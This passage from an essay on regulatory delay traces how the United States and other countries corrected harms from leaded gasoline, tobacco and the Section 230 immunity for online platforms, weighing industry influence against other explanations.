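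Patterson's argument undermined Kehoe's first claim. If everyone on earth has absorbed lead from industry, then finding lead in everyone does not show that it is natural, or that the usual amount is safe. Patterson had measured contamination but inferred the harm from how far modern levels exceeded natural ones, so his argument did not prove that the usual amount was unsafe either. Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish his conclusions.

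Kehoe and Patterson both testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe maintained that his research had settled the matter. Patterson told the senators that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. He lost research funding over his stand, and members of a Caltech board who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him. He found other support, and his later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed the lead contamination.

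### The EPA's rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives that endangered health or disabled pollution controls on cars. Lead disabled the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to clean exhaust gases. In January 1971, the EPA announced that it would consider restricting lead on both grounds. According to Oren's *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards?*, the agency then moved fairly quickly to protect converters but stalled on the health grounds.

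In January 1973 the EPA issued the converter rule. Judge Wright summarised it in a later case as barring leaded gasoline from cars with converters and requiring widespread sale of an unleaded grade. The health rule was meant for the millions of older cars. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the job of drafting it fell to them, a young doctor and a recent graduate, because nobody else was available.

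The EPA's first proposal, of 23 February 1972, aimed to keep lead in the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. Critics, including independent scientists, objected that the equation linking lead in air to lead in blood was unreliable. The EPA accepted the objection and in January 1973 issued a new proposal, which emphasised the lead that settles in dust and dirt that small children swallow. This is much the kind of improvement through criticism that Lindblom expected from mutual adjustment. The EPA also chose not to rely on Patterson's findings, although its staff thought he was probably right. The findings were hard to convert into a limit on lead per gallon of gasoline, and the staff feared that a successful attack on one famous scientist would defeat the whole rule.

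Industry opposed the rule, and so did the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, also opposed it, writing that there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that people needed lead for growth. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, which strengthened the objection that refiners would need more crude oil to replace the lead.

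The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for unreasonable delay. On 28 October 1973 a federal appeals court gave the agency thirty days to decide. The EPA issued the rule on 28 November according to the court, or on 6 December according to Bridbord and Hanson. The rule required refiners to cut the average lead content of all gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

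Ethyl and other companies sued, and in December 1974 two of three judges on the same appeals court set the rule aside. The D.C. Circuit's decision, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), required the EPA to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this lead alone caused a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population. This came very close to writing Kehoe's standard into law. People also take in lead from food and paint, and nobody can tell the sources apart once the lead is in the blood, so the EPA could hardly have met the test however dangerous the exhaust was.

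The full court reversed the decision in March 1976 by five votes to four, so one changed vote would have left the health rule struck down. Congress had allowed the EPA to act against additives that "will endanger" health. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Wright reasoned that danger means a threat of harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk, and it could consider how exhaust added to the lead people already absorbed from other sources. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and the limits took effect that year.

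### The attempt to relax the rule

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits, and everyone involved expected it to weaken them, according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*. The following February the EPA asked for comments on whether to relax the limits for all refiners or only for small ones (Whittemore, *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*). But the rules it issued in October 1982 were stricter. They required many small refiners, which had been allowed looser limits, to meet a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline by July 1983 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

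Loeb is most surprised that many refiners who had long fought regulation now opposed the White House. One likely reason is that large refiners already faced the stricter limits and did not want smaller competitors to keep selling cheaper leaded fuel. If so, the correction survived partly because some firms now profited from it.

New evidence also helped. Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, showed that the lead in Americans' blood fell closely in line with the lead in gasoline between 1976 and 1980. Nobody could have shown this earlier, because nearly every American child had carried more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had no low-exposure group for comparison. As Lindblom expected, officials learned from one step how to take the next, although they had to take the first on incomplete evidence.

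In 1985 the EPA issued rules that, in Judge Silberman's words, "significantly reduced" the lead permitted in gasoline. According to Kovarik, the limit dropped from 1.1 to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. A ban on the remaining leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996.

### What ended the delay

The catalytic converter probably did the most to ensure that leaded gasoline would eventually disappear. It also changed the car industry's interests. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 it favoured converters as the way to meet the new emission standards, so it needed unleaded fuel. Within about two years of the Act, the EPA had ordered stations to supply unleaded fuel. The health rule offered General Motors no benefit and threatened what was left of Ethyl's market. The EPA issued it only after a court order, and more than two years of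 litigation followed.

That difference supports the asymmetry thesis, but other things differed too. Researchers could demonstrate in a laboratory that lead ruins a converter, while the harm to children was still in dispute. The EPA also had a deadline for the converter rule, because manufacturers planned to install converters in 1975 models. Both the law and the agency were new, so a change in General Motors' interests cannot explain everything that followed.

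Converters alone would have phased out leaded gasoline slowly, since people keep their cars for years. Leaded fuel still made up 40 percent of sales in 1985. A faster phase-out required the health rule, which in turn required an agency with no history with the industry. The older health department opposed the rule throughout. Even the new agency might not have acted without NRDC's suit. John Quarles, then a senior EPA official, later admitted that the agency "might easily have postponed action indefinitely". Independent research gave the agency evidence it could defend in court, but Patterson's work had been public since 1965, so good evidence alone was not enough.

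New York and several other cities had banned leaded gasoline outright, but Oren notes that the EPA's weaker federal limits overrode those bans. A local ban might have shown within a few years how removing lead from gasoline affected the lead levels in children's blood.

### Predicted and actual costs

At the EPA's hearings, opponents warned that the rule could endanger as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson report that only one refinery, which was small and old, closed supposedly because of the lead rules. They wrote the regulation and may be inclined to see its costs as low, but an error that large in the opponents' warning is hard to attribute to Bridbord and Hanson's bias.

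The EPA also made the change cheaper than it would have been under a uniform limit by letting refiners that used less lead than the rule allowed sell the difference to other refiners or keep it for later. Newell and Rogers estimate in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that this saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and that letting refiners keep unused allowances sped up the reduction. Opponents in 1972 could not have known about these arrangements, which may explain part of their error. In 1996 the World Bank recommended that every country stop using leaded gasoline and estimated that savings on health care alone were worth more than ten times the cost of switching.

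### The health toll and the correction time

In the early 1970s American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022), leaded gasoline caused lower intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children worldwide, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults. Scientists now recognise no safe level of lead. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 percent in the late 1970s to less than 5 percent by the early 1990s.

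Changes in paint, plumbing and canned food contributed to the fall in lead exposure. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) acknowledge in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* that smelter closures also contributed in some places. They compared old and new hair from residents of the Salt Lake City area, some of it from childhood keepsakes, and found about one-hundredth as much lead after 2020 as in the 1960s and 1970s. They had only 47 samples, but Angrand and colleagues found that blood lead fell along with gasoline lead in many countries.

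Counted from three different starting points, the United States took this long to correct the mistake:

| Starting point | Years to the first health-based limit (1976) | Years to near-total removal (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings, 1922 | 53 | 63 |
| Patterson's article, 1965 | 10–11 | 20–21 |
| EPA's finding of danger, 1973 | 2 | 12 |

Measuring the delay from the date of scientific agreement instead would give the absurd result that the government corrected the mistake early, because most specialists still doubted the danger when the EPA acted in 1973. Strong evidence that low levels of lead impair children's learning came later in the decade, notably from Herbert Needleman, who compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their performance at school. Companies that can postpone scientific agreement can make a very slow correction look prompt, so any study that measures delay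 from that agreement will understate their influence.

### New Zealand and the end of leaded car fuel

Countries that acted later already had research to act on. In New Zealand, a government advisory body called for less lead in 1974, when the country's gasoline contained 0.84 grams per litre, the most in the world and about 50 percent above the American average. In 1981 the Toxic Substances Board recommended removing the lead. The government began to reduce it in 1986 and did not end sales of leaded gasoline until 1996.

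Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, blame the delay on weak agencies, the lack of a precautionary policy and lobbying by Associated Octel, the British supplier of the additive. The Ministry of Energy wanted a national survey of blood lead before any decision, and Octel supported the survey. Octel's chief medical officer also advised an air pollution official not to put monitors near busy junctions, because the high readings caused "unnecessary alarm". In the mid-1990s the company ran advertisements that linked unleaded fuel to cancer, and the energy minister wavered. According to Wilson and Horrocks, the country finally switched to unleaded fuel because it could not use newer engines without it.

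Horrocks had worked on the issue for Friends of the Earth. He and Wilson could not separate the effect of lobbying from that of administrative weakness, and at one point reporters had trouble finding out which ministry was in charge. But the delay is hard to explain by scientific doubt alone, because by 1986 officials had the American results and a review by the country's own Royal Society.

Other market economies moved much faster. Japan introduced unleaded gasoline in 1972, and by 1981 less than 3 percent of the gasoline sold there was leaded. Business influence may slow the correction of this kind of mistake, but it evidently does not determine the speed by itself.

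Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded fuel for cars, in 2021, which Angrand and colleagues count as 99 years after the additive was first used in motor fuel. Small piston-engine aircraft and some racing cars were still burning leaded gasoline in 2022. The American ban of 1996 had exempted both, and environmental groups had sued the EPA over the aircraft fuel in 2012.

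## Tobacco and the loss of regulators' authority

Cigarette companies never controlled the evidence of harm as thoroughly as Ethyl did. University and government scientists did most of the important research on smoking and lung cancer, and they had convinced most specialists by the early 1960s. Regulation did not follow soon afterwards, so missing evidence was not the only cause of delay. Three US agencies came close to regulating cigarettes between 1964 and 1996, and each time Congress or the courts removed their power to do it.

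### The evidence and the campaign of doubt

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people. Doll and Hill matched 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Both numbers were small because nearly all British men smoked, but the cancer patients included far more heavy smokers. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their backs.

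The best scientific objection was that something else might cause both the smoking and the cancer. Ronald Fisher, a great statistician who smoked a pipe and advised British tobacco manufacturers for a fee, suggested a gene. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what this would require. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking itself does nothing. Then:

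share of smokers with the gene ≥ 9 × share of non-smokers with the gene

The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It would also have to be uncommon among non-smokers, because if 20 percent of them had it, 180 percent of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. Nobody had found such a gene.

The companies had organised their response by then. Their presidents met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration" and to fund research through a new committee. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *The Cigarette Century* (2007) that the firm's head, John Hill, thought a flat denial would fail. Hill advised the companies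 to sponsor science and keep calling for more, which would make the question look open for as long as they funded the research.

In private, people in the industry were less doubtful. Three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive". The company wrote in a 1969 document that "doubt is our product".

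This history got its most thorough test in court. In 1999 the US Justice Department sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law that Congress had written for organised crime. After a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and the companies' marketing to the young. She found that their research body had mostly funded work that did not address whether smoking causes disease, and that lawyers had chosen some of the projects. Brandt was not a neutral historian, because he had testified for the government, but the companies' lawyers could cross-examine him. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

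The punishment was light. An appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law did not let the government recover past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but their appeals over the wording delayed the first ones until November 2017.

It is harder to say how much delay the campaign caused. Robert Proctor, another historian who has testified against the industry, notes that only about a third of American doctors in 1960 thought the case against cigarettes was established. Many doctors smoked and might have resisted the evidence anyway, but the industry's demand for ever more proof, much like Kehoe's standard for lead, gave them a respectable reason to resist it.

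### The warning rule of 1964

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry had been allowed to veto any candidate for the committee, so it would have had difficulty calling the members biased. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed to require warnings. In June it issued a rule under which every cigarette pack and advertisement would have to state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

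The FTC postponed the rule at the request of a House committee chairman, and in July 1965 Congress replaced it with a law requiring a milder warning on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The law required no warning in advertisements, barred the FTC from requiring one there for four years, and stopped states from adding their own warnings to packs.

Congress acted quickly compared with the response to leaded gasoline. Packs carried a warning within two years of the Surgeon General's report, before those in almost any other country. However, the tobacco companies could tolerate this warning, and it protected them from stricter ones. It also let them argue in court that a smoker who became ill had known the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the warning law barred smokers from suing over inadequate warnings in advertisements, although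 they could still sue for fraud.

That later version, which President Nixon signed in 1970, also banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Broadcasters had more to lose from the ban than cigarette companies did. Since 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free time to messages against smoking. Cigarette sales per adult fell about 7 percent between 1966 and 1970. After the commercials ended in January 1971, stations stopped running most of the free messages, and sales per adult rose over the next two years.

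### The amendment of 1976

The Consumer Product Safety Commission opened in 1973. Its founding law excluded tobacco, but the commission had inherited an older law on hazardous substances that did not. In 1974 Senator Frank Moss and the American Public Health Association asked it to use the older law to ban cigarettes that yielded more than 21 milligrams of tar. A majority of the commissioners decided they lacked the power to do so, but a federal judge ruled in April 1975 that they had it.

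Congress amended the older law in May 1976 to exclude tobacco. The amendment was a short passage in a general bill about the Commission, a tactic that Cameron's textbook recommends. The Commission hadn't wanted the power, and it might well have rejected Moss's petition on other grounds. After the amendment, it could not have acted even if later evidence or new commissioners had changed its mind.

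### The FDA's rule and the law of 2009

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long said it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. It changed its position in the 1990s, partly because company documents showed that manufacturers had designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. In August 1996 it issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. The rule set a national minimum age of 18, required shops to check identification, and restricted vending machines and advertising that appealed to children.

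The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest threat to public health in the country. But she reasoned that the FDA's governing law requires it to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so the agency would have had to ban cigarettes, which Congress plainly did not intend. She cited the tobacco laws Congress had passed since 1965 as evidence that it had reserved tobacco regulation for itself.

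This is a reasonable reading of the law, and the judges need not have been favouring the industry. The industry influenced the case indirectly, through statutes that Congress had written decades earlier. A concession that companies win in one dispute can therefore limit what a different agency can do thirty-five years later.

A bill to give the FDA the missing authority had already failed in the Senate in 1998, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed. President Obama signed such a bill in June 2009. It let the FDA regulate the contents, labels and marketing of cigarettes, but not ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. By then Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported regulation. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising help the brand that is already most popular. Reform passed after part of the industry had come to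 expect some benefit from it, as had the refiners who defended the lead limits in 1982.

| Step towards regulation | What removed the power | Time until removal | When a similar power returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC requires warnings on packs and in advertisements, June 1964 | Act of Congress, July 1965 | 13 months | 1972, when companies agreed with the FTC to put warnings in advertisements |
| Judge rules that the product safety commission may regulate cigarettes, April 1975 | Act of Congress, May 1976 | 13 months | 2009, for the FDA |
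| FDA issues its rule on sales and advertising, August 1996 | Supreme Court, March 2000 | 3 years 7 months | 2009 |

Inertia is a poor explanation for this pattern, because Congress could evidently act on tobacco within about a year when the industry needed it to. Both acts had to clear the same committees, chambers and presidency that later delayed the return of federal authority over tobacco for thirty-three years.

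Each removal of a power restored the situation that had existed before the agency acted, so the companies' aversion to losses may partly explain how quickly the removals happened. The table also contains only powers that the agencies lost, so it omits, for example, the free broadcast messages of 1967, which the courts upheld, and the ban on smoking on domestic flights, which Congress itself passed at the end of the 1980s.

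### Graphic warnings

The 2009 law ordered the FDA to put pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packs. At the end of 2026, American packs still carry the text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984.

The FDA issued its first set of picture warnings for cigarettes in 2011. A federal appeals court struck them down in 2012, finding that the agency had not offered "a shred of evidence" that they would directly reduce smoking. The FDA published a new rule in March 2020. A judge in Texas struck it down in December 2022 on free speech grounds, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed him in March 2024. In January 2025 the same judge suspended the rule, this time because the 2009 law listed nine warnings and the FDA had written eleven. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that the Fifth Circuit agreed in August 2026 that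 the agency had probably exceeded its authority by creating two new warnings.

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Califf (2026) considers the difference between nine and eleven warnings trivial compared with the lives at stake. Califf, a cardiologist and former head of the FDA, complains that companies can choose sympathetic courts and notes that about 140 countries already require such pictures. He also finds it odd that the FDA estimated the rule would cost industry $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion over ten years but did not estimate how many lives the pictures would save. The 2012 decision is a likely reason. After losing that case because it could not prove that pictures reduce smoking, the agency defended the new ones on the ground that they help people understand the risks. That made the rule easier to defend on free speech grounds but left the public without an estimate of how many deaths the delay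 would cause. Califf thinks it may be thousands, though he does not show a calculation.

Each of these rulings was at least arguable. But the companies could raise a new objection whenever one failed, and they kept selling in the old packs while the courts considered each one.

### The menthol ban

Congress banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol, which makes smoke feel less harsh, and left the FDA to decide whether to ban it. The FDA proposed doing so in 2022. According to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026), menthols account for more than a third of American cigarette sales, about 80 percent of Black smokers use them, and research suggests that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over forty years.

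The FDA received 175,000 comments on its proposal to ban menthol cigarettes. Researchers at Rutgers University found that 97 percent were form letters against the ban, and nearly half the letters matched the wording of campaigns run by Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, or its competitor Reynolds American. The letters mostly ignored health and argued about adult choice, crime, tax revenue and small shops. The FDA missed its deadlines of August 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the "immense amount of feedback", and the Trump administration dropped it in 2025. Menthol cigarettes remain legal under federal law, although Massachusetts and California ban shops from selling them.

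The Examination concludes that the letters seem to have worked, but the coming election is at least as good an explanation. President Biden needed the votes of Black Americans. Civil rights and police organisations, some of which had taken tobacco money, told the White House that a ban would lead to illegal sales and biased policing. Officials who already wanted to wait until after November could cite the letters as a reason. Still, the ban's opponents had far more resources. Phillip Gardiner, who campaigned for the ban, said they "sent in 250,000 letters and our organization sent in one".

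### Slow approval for new nicotine products

Tobacco regulation is also evidence against the asymmetry thesis, because the 2009 law treats cigarettes more leniently than vapes, which are much less dangerous, though not harmless. Cigarettes that were on the market in February 2007 can stay there, whereas a new vape or nicotine pouch needs the FDA's permission.

The FDA was supposed to decide on each application within 180 days. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine* (2026) describes a huge backlog and routine violations of the deadline. If smokers would have switched to the delayed products, the delay is a burdensome mistake that has lasted for years. It also hurts some of the largest tobacco companies. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds complain that they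 wait for years while illegal Chinese products fill the market.

Companies did get relief in 2026. In May, Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that looser FDA regulation could bring hundreds more vapes and pouches to market. In August, a day after its ruling on graphic warnings, the Fifth Circuit told the agency to rethink its repeated refusals of flavoured vapes (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). In September the FDA (2026) announced a review of the approval rule itself. It is unclear whether these changes correct a mistake or make a new one, since nicotine is addictive and the new products also attract teenagers. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to stop the looser policy. Even so, large companies needed years to get a costly rule changed.

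### New Zealand's law and its repeal

New Zealand passed a new tobacco law in December 2022. RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024) reports that it would have removed 95 percent of the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600 and banned sales to anyone born after 1 January 2009. Modelling behind the law, summarised in *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities*, predicted that it would prevent over 8,000 deaths in twenty years.

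The law came eleven years after a centre-right government adopted the goal of a smoke-free country in 2011. A new coalition announced the law's repeal in November 2023, and Parliament passed the repeal less than four months later, on 28 February 2024, before any of the three main measures had taken effect. The government used urgency, a procedure that leaves out committee hearings and public submissions, as the public health research centre PHCC notes.

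The minister responsible, Casey Costello, called the law an untested regime with "a focus on prohibition" and argued that vaping was already helping people to quit. *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) compared speeches by coalition politicians with the tobacco companies' submissions and found the same arguments about prohibition and crime. The companies had also supported campaigns that appeared to be run by independent shopkeepers. The similar arguments suggest that the companies may have influenced the politicians, but conservative politicians often object to bans without being lobbied, and Hoek and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to document how the companies lobbied.

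The results so far do not settle who was right. New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Smoking and vaping* (2026) reports that 5.9 percent of adults smoked daily in 2025/26, down from 16.4 percent in 2011/12, and smoking kept falling after the repeal. Daily vaping has reached 11.2 percent. But the goal was under 5 percent daily smoking in every ethnic group by 2025, and 13.9 percent of Māori still smoke every day. The models' prediction that removing the nicotine would work fastest cannot be tested until a country tries it.

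### Britain's slower version

Britain borrowed only the generational ban. A Conservative government announced it in October 2023, its bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and a Labour government passed a new one in April 2026. Nixon (2026) points out in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* that this was almost a thousand days after the announcement. Nixon runs Philip Morris International's British and Irish business but calls the law a step forward. Selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 becomes an offence on 1 January 2027 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026).

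The first people affected turn 18 that day, so nobody who could already buy cigarettes legally loses the right to do so. This is almost pure muddling through, a small step repeated every year. Taking such a small step probably helped the law survive a change of government, but it also delays the benefits. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future*, a statement from a charity that campaigned for the law, estimates that it will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. Smoking now kills about 60,000 people a year in England alone. Companies will lose very little revenue at first, and a later Parliament could repeal the law, as New Zealand's did.

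### What reduced smoking

Smoking declined greatly despite these delays. Gallup found that 45 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1954. By August 2026 the figure was 11 percent, according to *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026). Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had caused 17.7 million early deaths in the United States since 1964 and that tobacco control had prevented another 8 million. The Surgeon General's report of that year estimated that smoking was still causing about 480,000 deaths a year.

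Much of the progress came through routes that bypassed the agencies in the table. Raising prices is the best understood of these. In rich countries, a 10 percent increase in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by roughly 4 percent, and poorer smokers respond more. Congress left the federal tax at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation removed almost three-quarters of its value. States did more. In 1988 Californians voted to add 25 cents a pack and spend part of the money on campaigns against smoking, bypassing a legislature where the industry had many allies.

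Lawsuits by individual smokers failed for four decades because juries tended to think that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 seven company heads told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, which a paralegal had copied from a law firm, became public. The states then sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and the companies' usual defence did not work because the states had not chosen the risk. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards and close their research council and lobbying institute. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once to cover the settlement, which also reduced smoking. Lawyers suing social media companies have since borrowed from these cases.

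Cities and counties, many of them in California, led on indoor smoking by restricting it in workplaces and restaurants from the 1970s onwards. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that "we could never win at the local level", where the activists knew the councillors personally. The industry responded by persuading state legislatures to forbid local rules stricter than the state's. Nineteen states had such laws at the end of 2004, but only twelve did five years later. As with the federal law of 1965, companies that could not win in front of one authority asked a higher one to take the matter away from it.

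These routes worked partly because there were many of them, as Lindblom would have expected. Correction took longest where it depended on a single body that the industry could block.

### Smokers, farmers and tax revenue

Smokers also resisted restrictions. About four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and many of them enjoyed it, disliked being told to quit, and voted. Officials who hesitated to take cigarettes away may have been responding to these voters rather than to business. This objection is most convincing for menthol, because a ban would have fallen mainly on one group of smokers and officials had an upcoming election to consider.

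This argument is much less convincing in the other cases. A warning in an advertisement takes nothing away from a smoker, yet Congress blocked such warnings in 1965. The 1996 rule was aimed at children. Smokers' preferences are also an uncertain guide, because most started in their teens and many wish they hadn't. In New Zealand, Hoek and colleagues report very strong support for removing nicotine from cigarettes, even among people who said they had voted for one of the parties that repealed the law.

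The decline of tobacco farming is a better rival explanation. The United States had about 512,000 tobacco farms in 1954, concentrated in southern states whose members of Congress often chaired important committees. From the 1930s the federal government limited how much tobacco farmers could grow and supported the price. By 2002 only about 57,000 farms were left. Congress ended the programme in 2004 and paid the owners of growing rights about $10 billion. The FDA gained authority over tobacco five years later. The decline in farming may have helped the bill pass as much as Philip Morris's support did, although both senators from North Carolina still voted against it.

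Governments also want the revenue from tobacco taxes. *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?* (Ait Ouakrim, Howe and colleagues, 2024) puts New Zealand's tobacco tax revenue at NZ$1.67 billion in 2022–23, or 1.5 percent of all tax revenue. *Thank you for smoking* (Canty and Hefler, 2023) describes how the incoming finance minister openly linked the repeal to her party's promised tax cuts. The repeal was also worth an estimated NZ$12.4 billion in revenue to the tobacco industry by 2040. The treasury and the companies therefore both had a financial interest in it, and nobody can tell from the outcome alone how much each interest mattered.

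The American settlement created a similar dependence. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty states, which had sued the industry only a few years before, asked the court to reduce the bond.

This fits Lindblom's account, in which business holds a privileged position because governments depend on it, except that governments can also depend on businesses they own. China's government owns the company that makes nearly half the world's cigarettes, and about half of Chinese men smoke.

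## Social media, legal immunity and disputed harm

Cigarette companies had to fend off one agency after another, whereas American internet companies got a single broad protection from lawsuits in February 1996. Congress passed it to reverse a court ruling that hardly anyone defended. The protection came eight years before Facebook, and it also covers every later platform. Social media is a harder case than lead or tobacco because scientists still disagree about how much it harms young people. If the harm is small, slow regulation may not be a mistake.

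### The Prodigy ruling

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its finance forum that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The brokerage, whose founder Jordan Belfort later went to prison for fraud, sued Prodigy for libel. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate its forums, had beaten a similar claim a few years earlier, as Quartz (2026) recounts. But Prodigy deleted some posts to keep its forums clean, and on 24 May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled that this made it a publisher, which could be liable for defamatory posts it failed to catch.

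The ruling penalised services for moderating users' posts. Suppose users post 100 libels on a forum and the staff remove 95. The forum would be liable for the other five, while a forum whose staff removed nothing would be liable for none. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day and could not afford to check them all, so its safest course was to stop checking. That troubled people who wanted less obscenity online. Free speech advocates worried instead that a service that feared lawsuits might severely restrict what people could post, a concern that EFF, a digital rights group, still emphasises.

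Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling. The House passed it 420 to 4 in August 1995. It became law as part of a large telecommunications bill in February 1996, so Congress had corrected a burdensome mistake within eight and a half months of the ruling.

Business power explains only part of that speed. Many of the online services' usual critics also wanted the change, and the telecommunications bill was already moving through Congress. Even Stratton Oakmont had dropped its suit after Prodigy apologised, according to the Digital Media Law Project. The people with the most to lose were those whom strangers would later defame online, and they could not yet know that they would be affected. The courts might also have corrected the mistake, though more slowly. New York's highest court took a much more lenient view of Prodigy's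 responsibilities in a different case in 1999.

### What the immunity covers

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or copyright infringement. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy Services*, Stepanyuk (2022) calls Section 230 arguably the most influential legal rule shaping the internet.

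Congress could have reversed the Prodigy ruling with a narrower law that protected only moderation. In 1997 a federal appeals court read Section 230 very broadly. Someone had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats and complained to America Online, but the posts kept appearing. The court held that the company was immune even after he had told it about them. It reasoned that services would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about. The European Union chose a middle course in 2000, under which a service keeps its immunity until it learns that particular material is illegal.

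*The Test of Time* (2016), a review of Section 230's first twenty years by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that the law had largely withstood increasingly creative challenges. Although Section 230 concerns who is responsible for a post, it also helped companies keep their own research private, which matters a great deal for correcting mistakes. A judge who finds a company immune usually dismisses the case at the start, before the plaintiff can demand internal documents.

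In 2018 Congress narrowed the immunity for services that facilitate sex trafficking. Facebook supported the final version of the bill. Dozens of broader bills failed over the next few years, partly because Republicans mostly wanted platforms to remove less content and Democrats mostly wanted them to remove more. In 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed limiting the immunity to platforms with adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, but smaller rivals would have had to build them.

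People disagree about whether the immunity is a mistake. Without it, many small forums and review sites would probably close or delete lawful criticism to avoid being sued. Still, the European rule suggests that a country can have online forums without protecting a company that knows about a libel and leaves it up. The quick repair of 1996 may have corrected a mistake that burdened companies but introduced a smaller one that profits them and has lasted thirty years.

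### What the companies know

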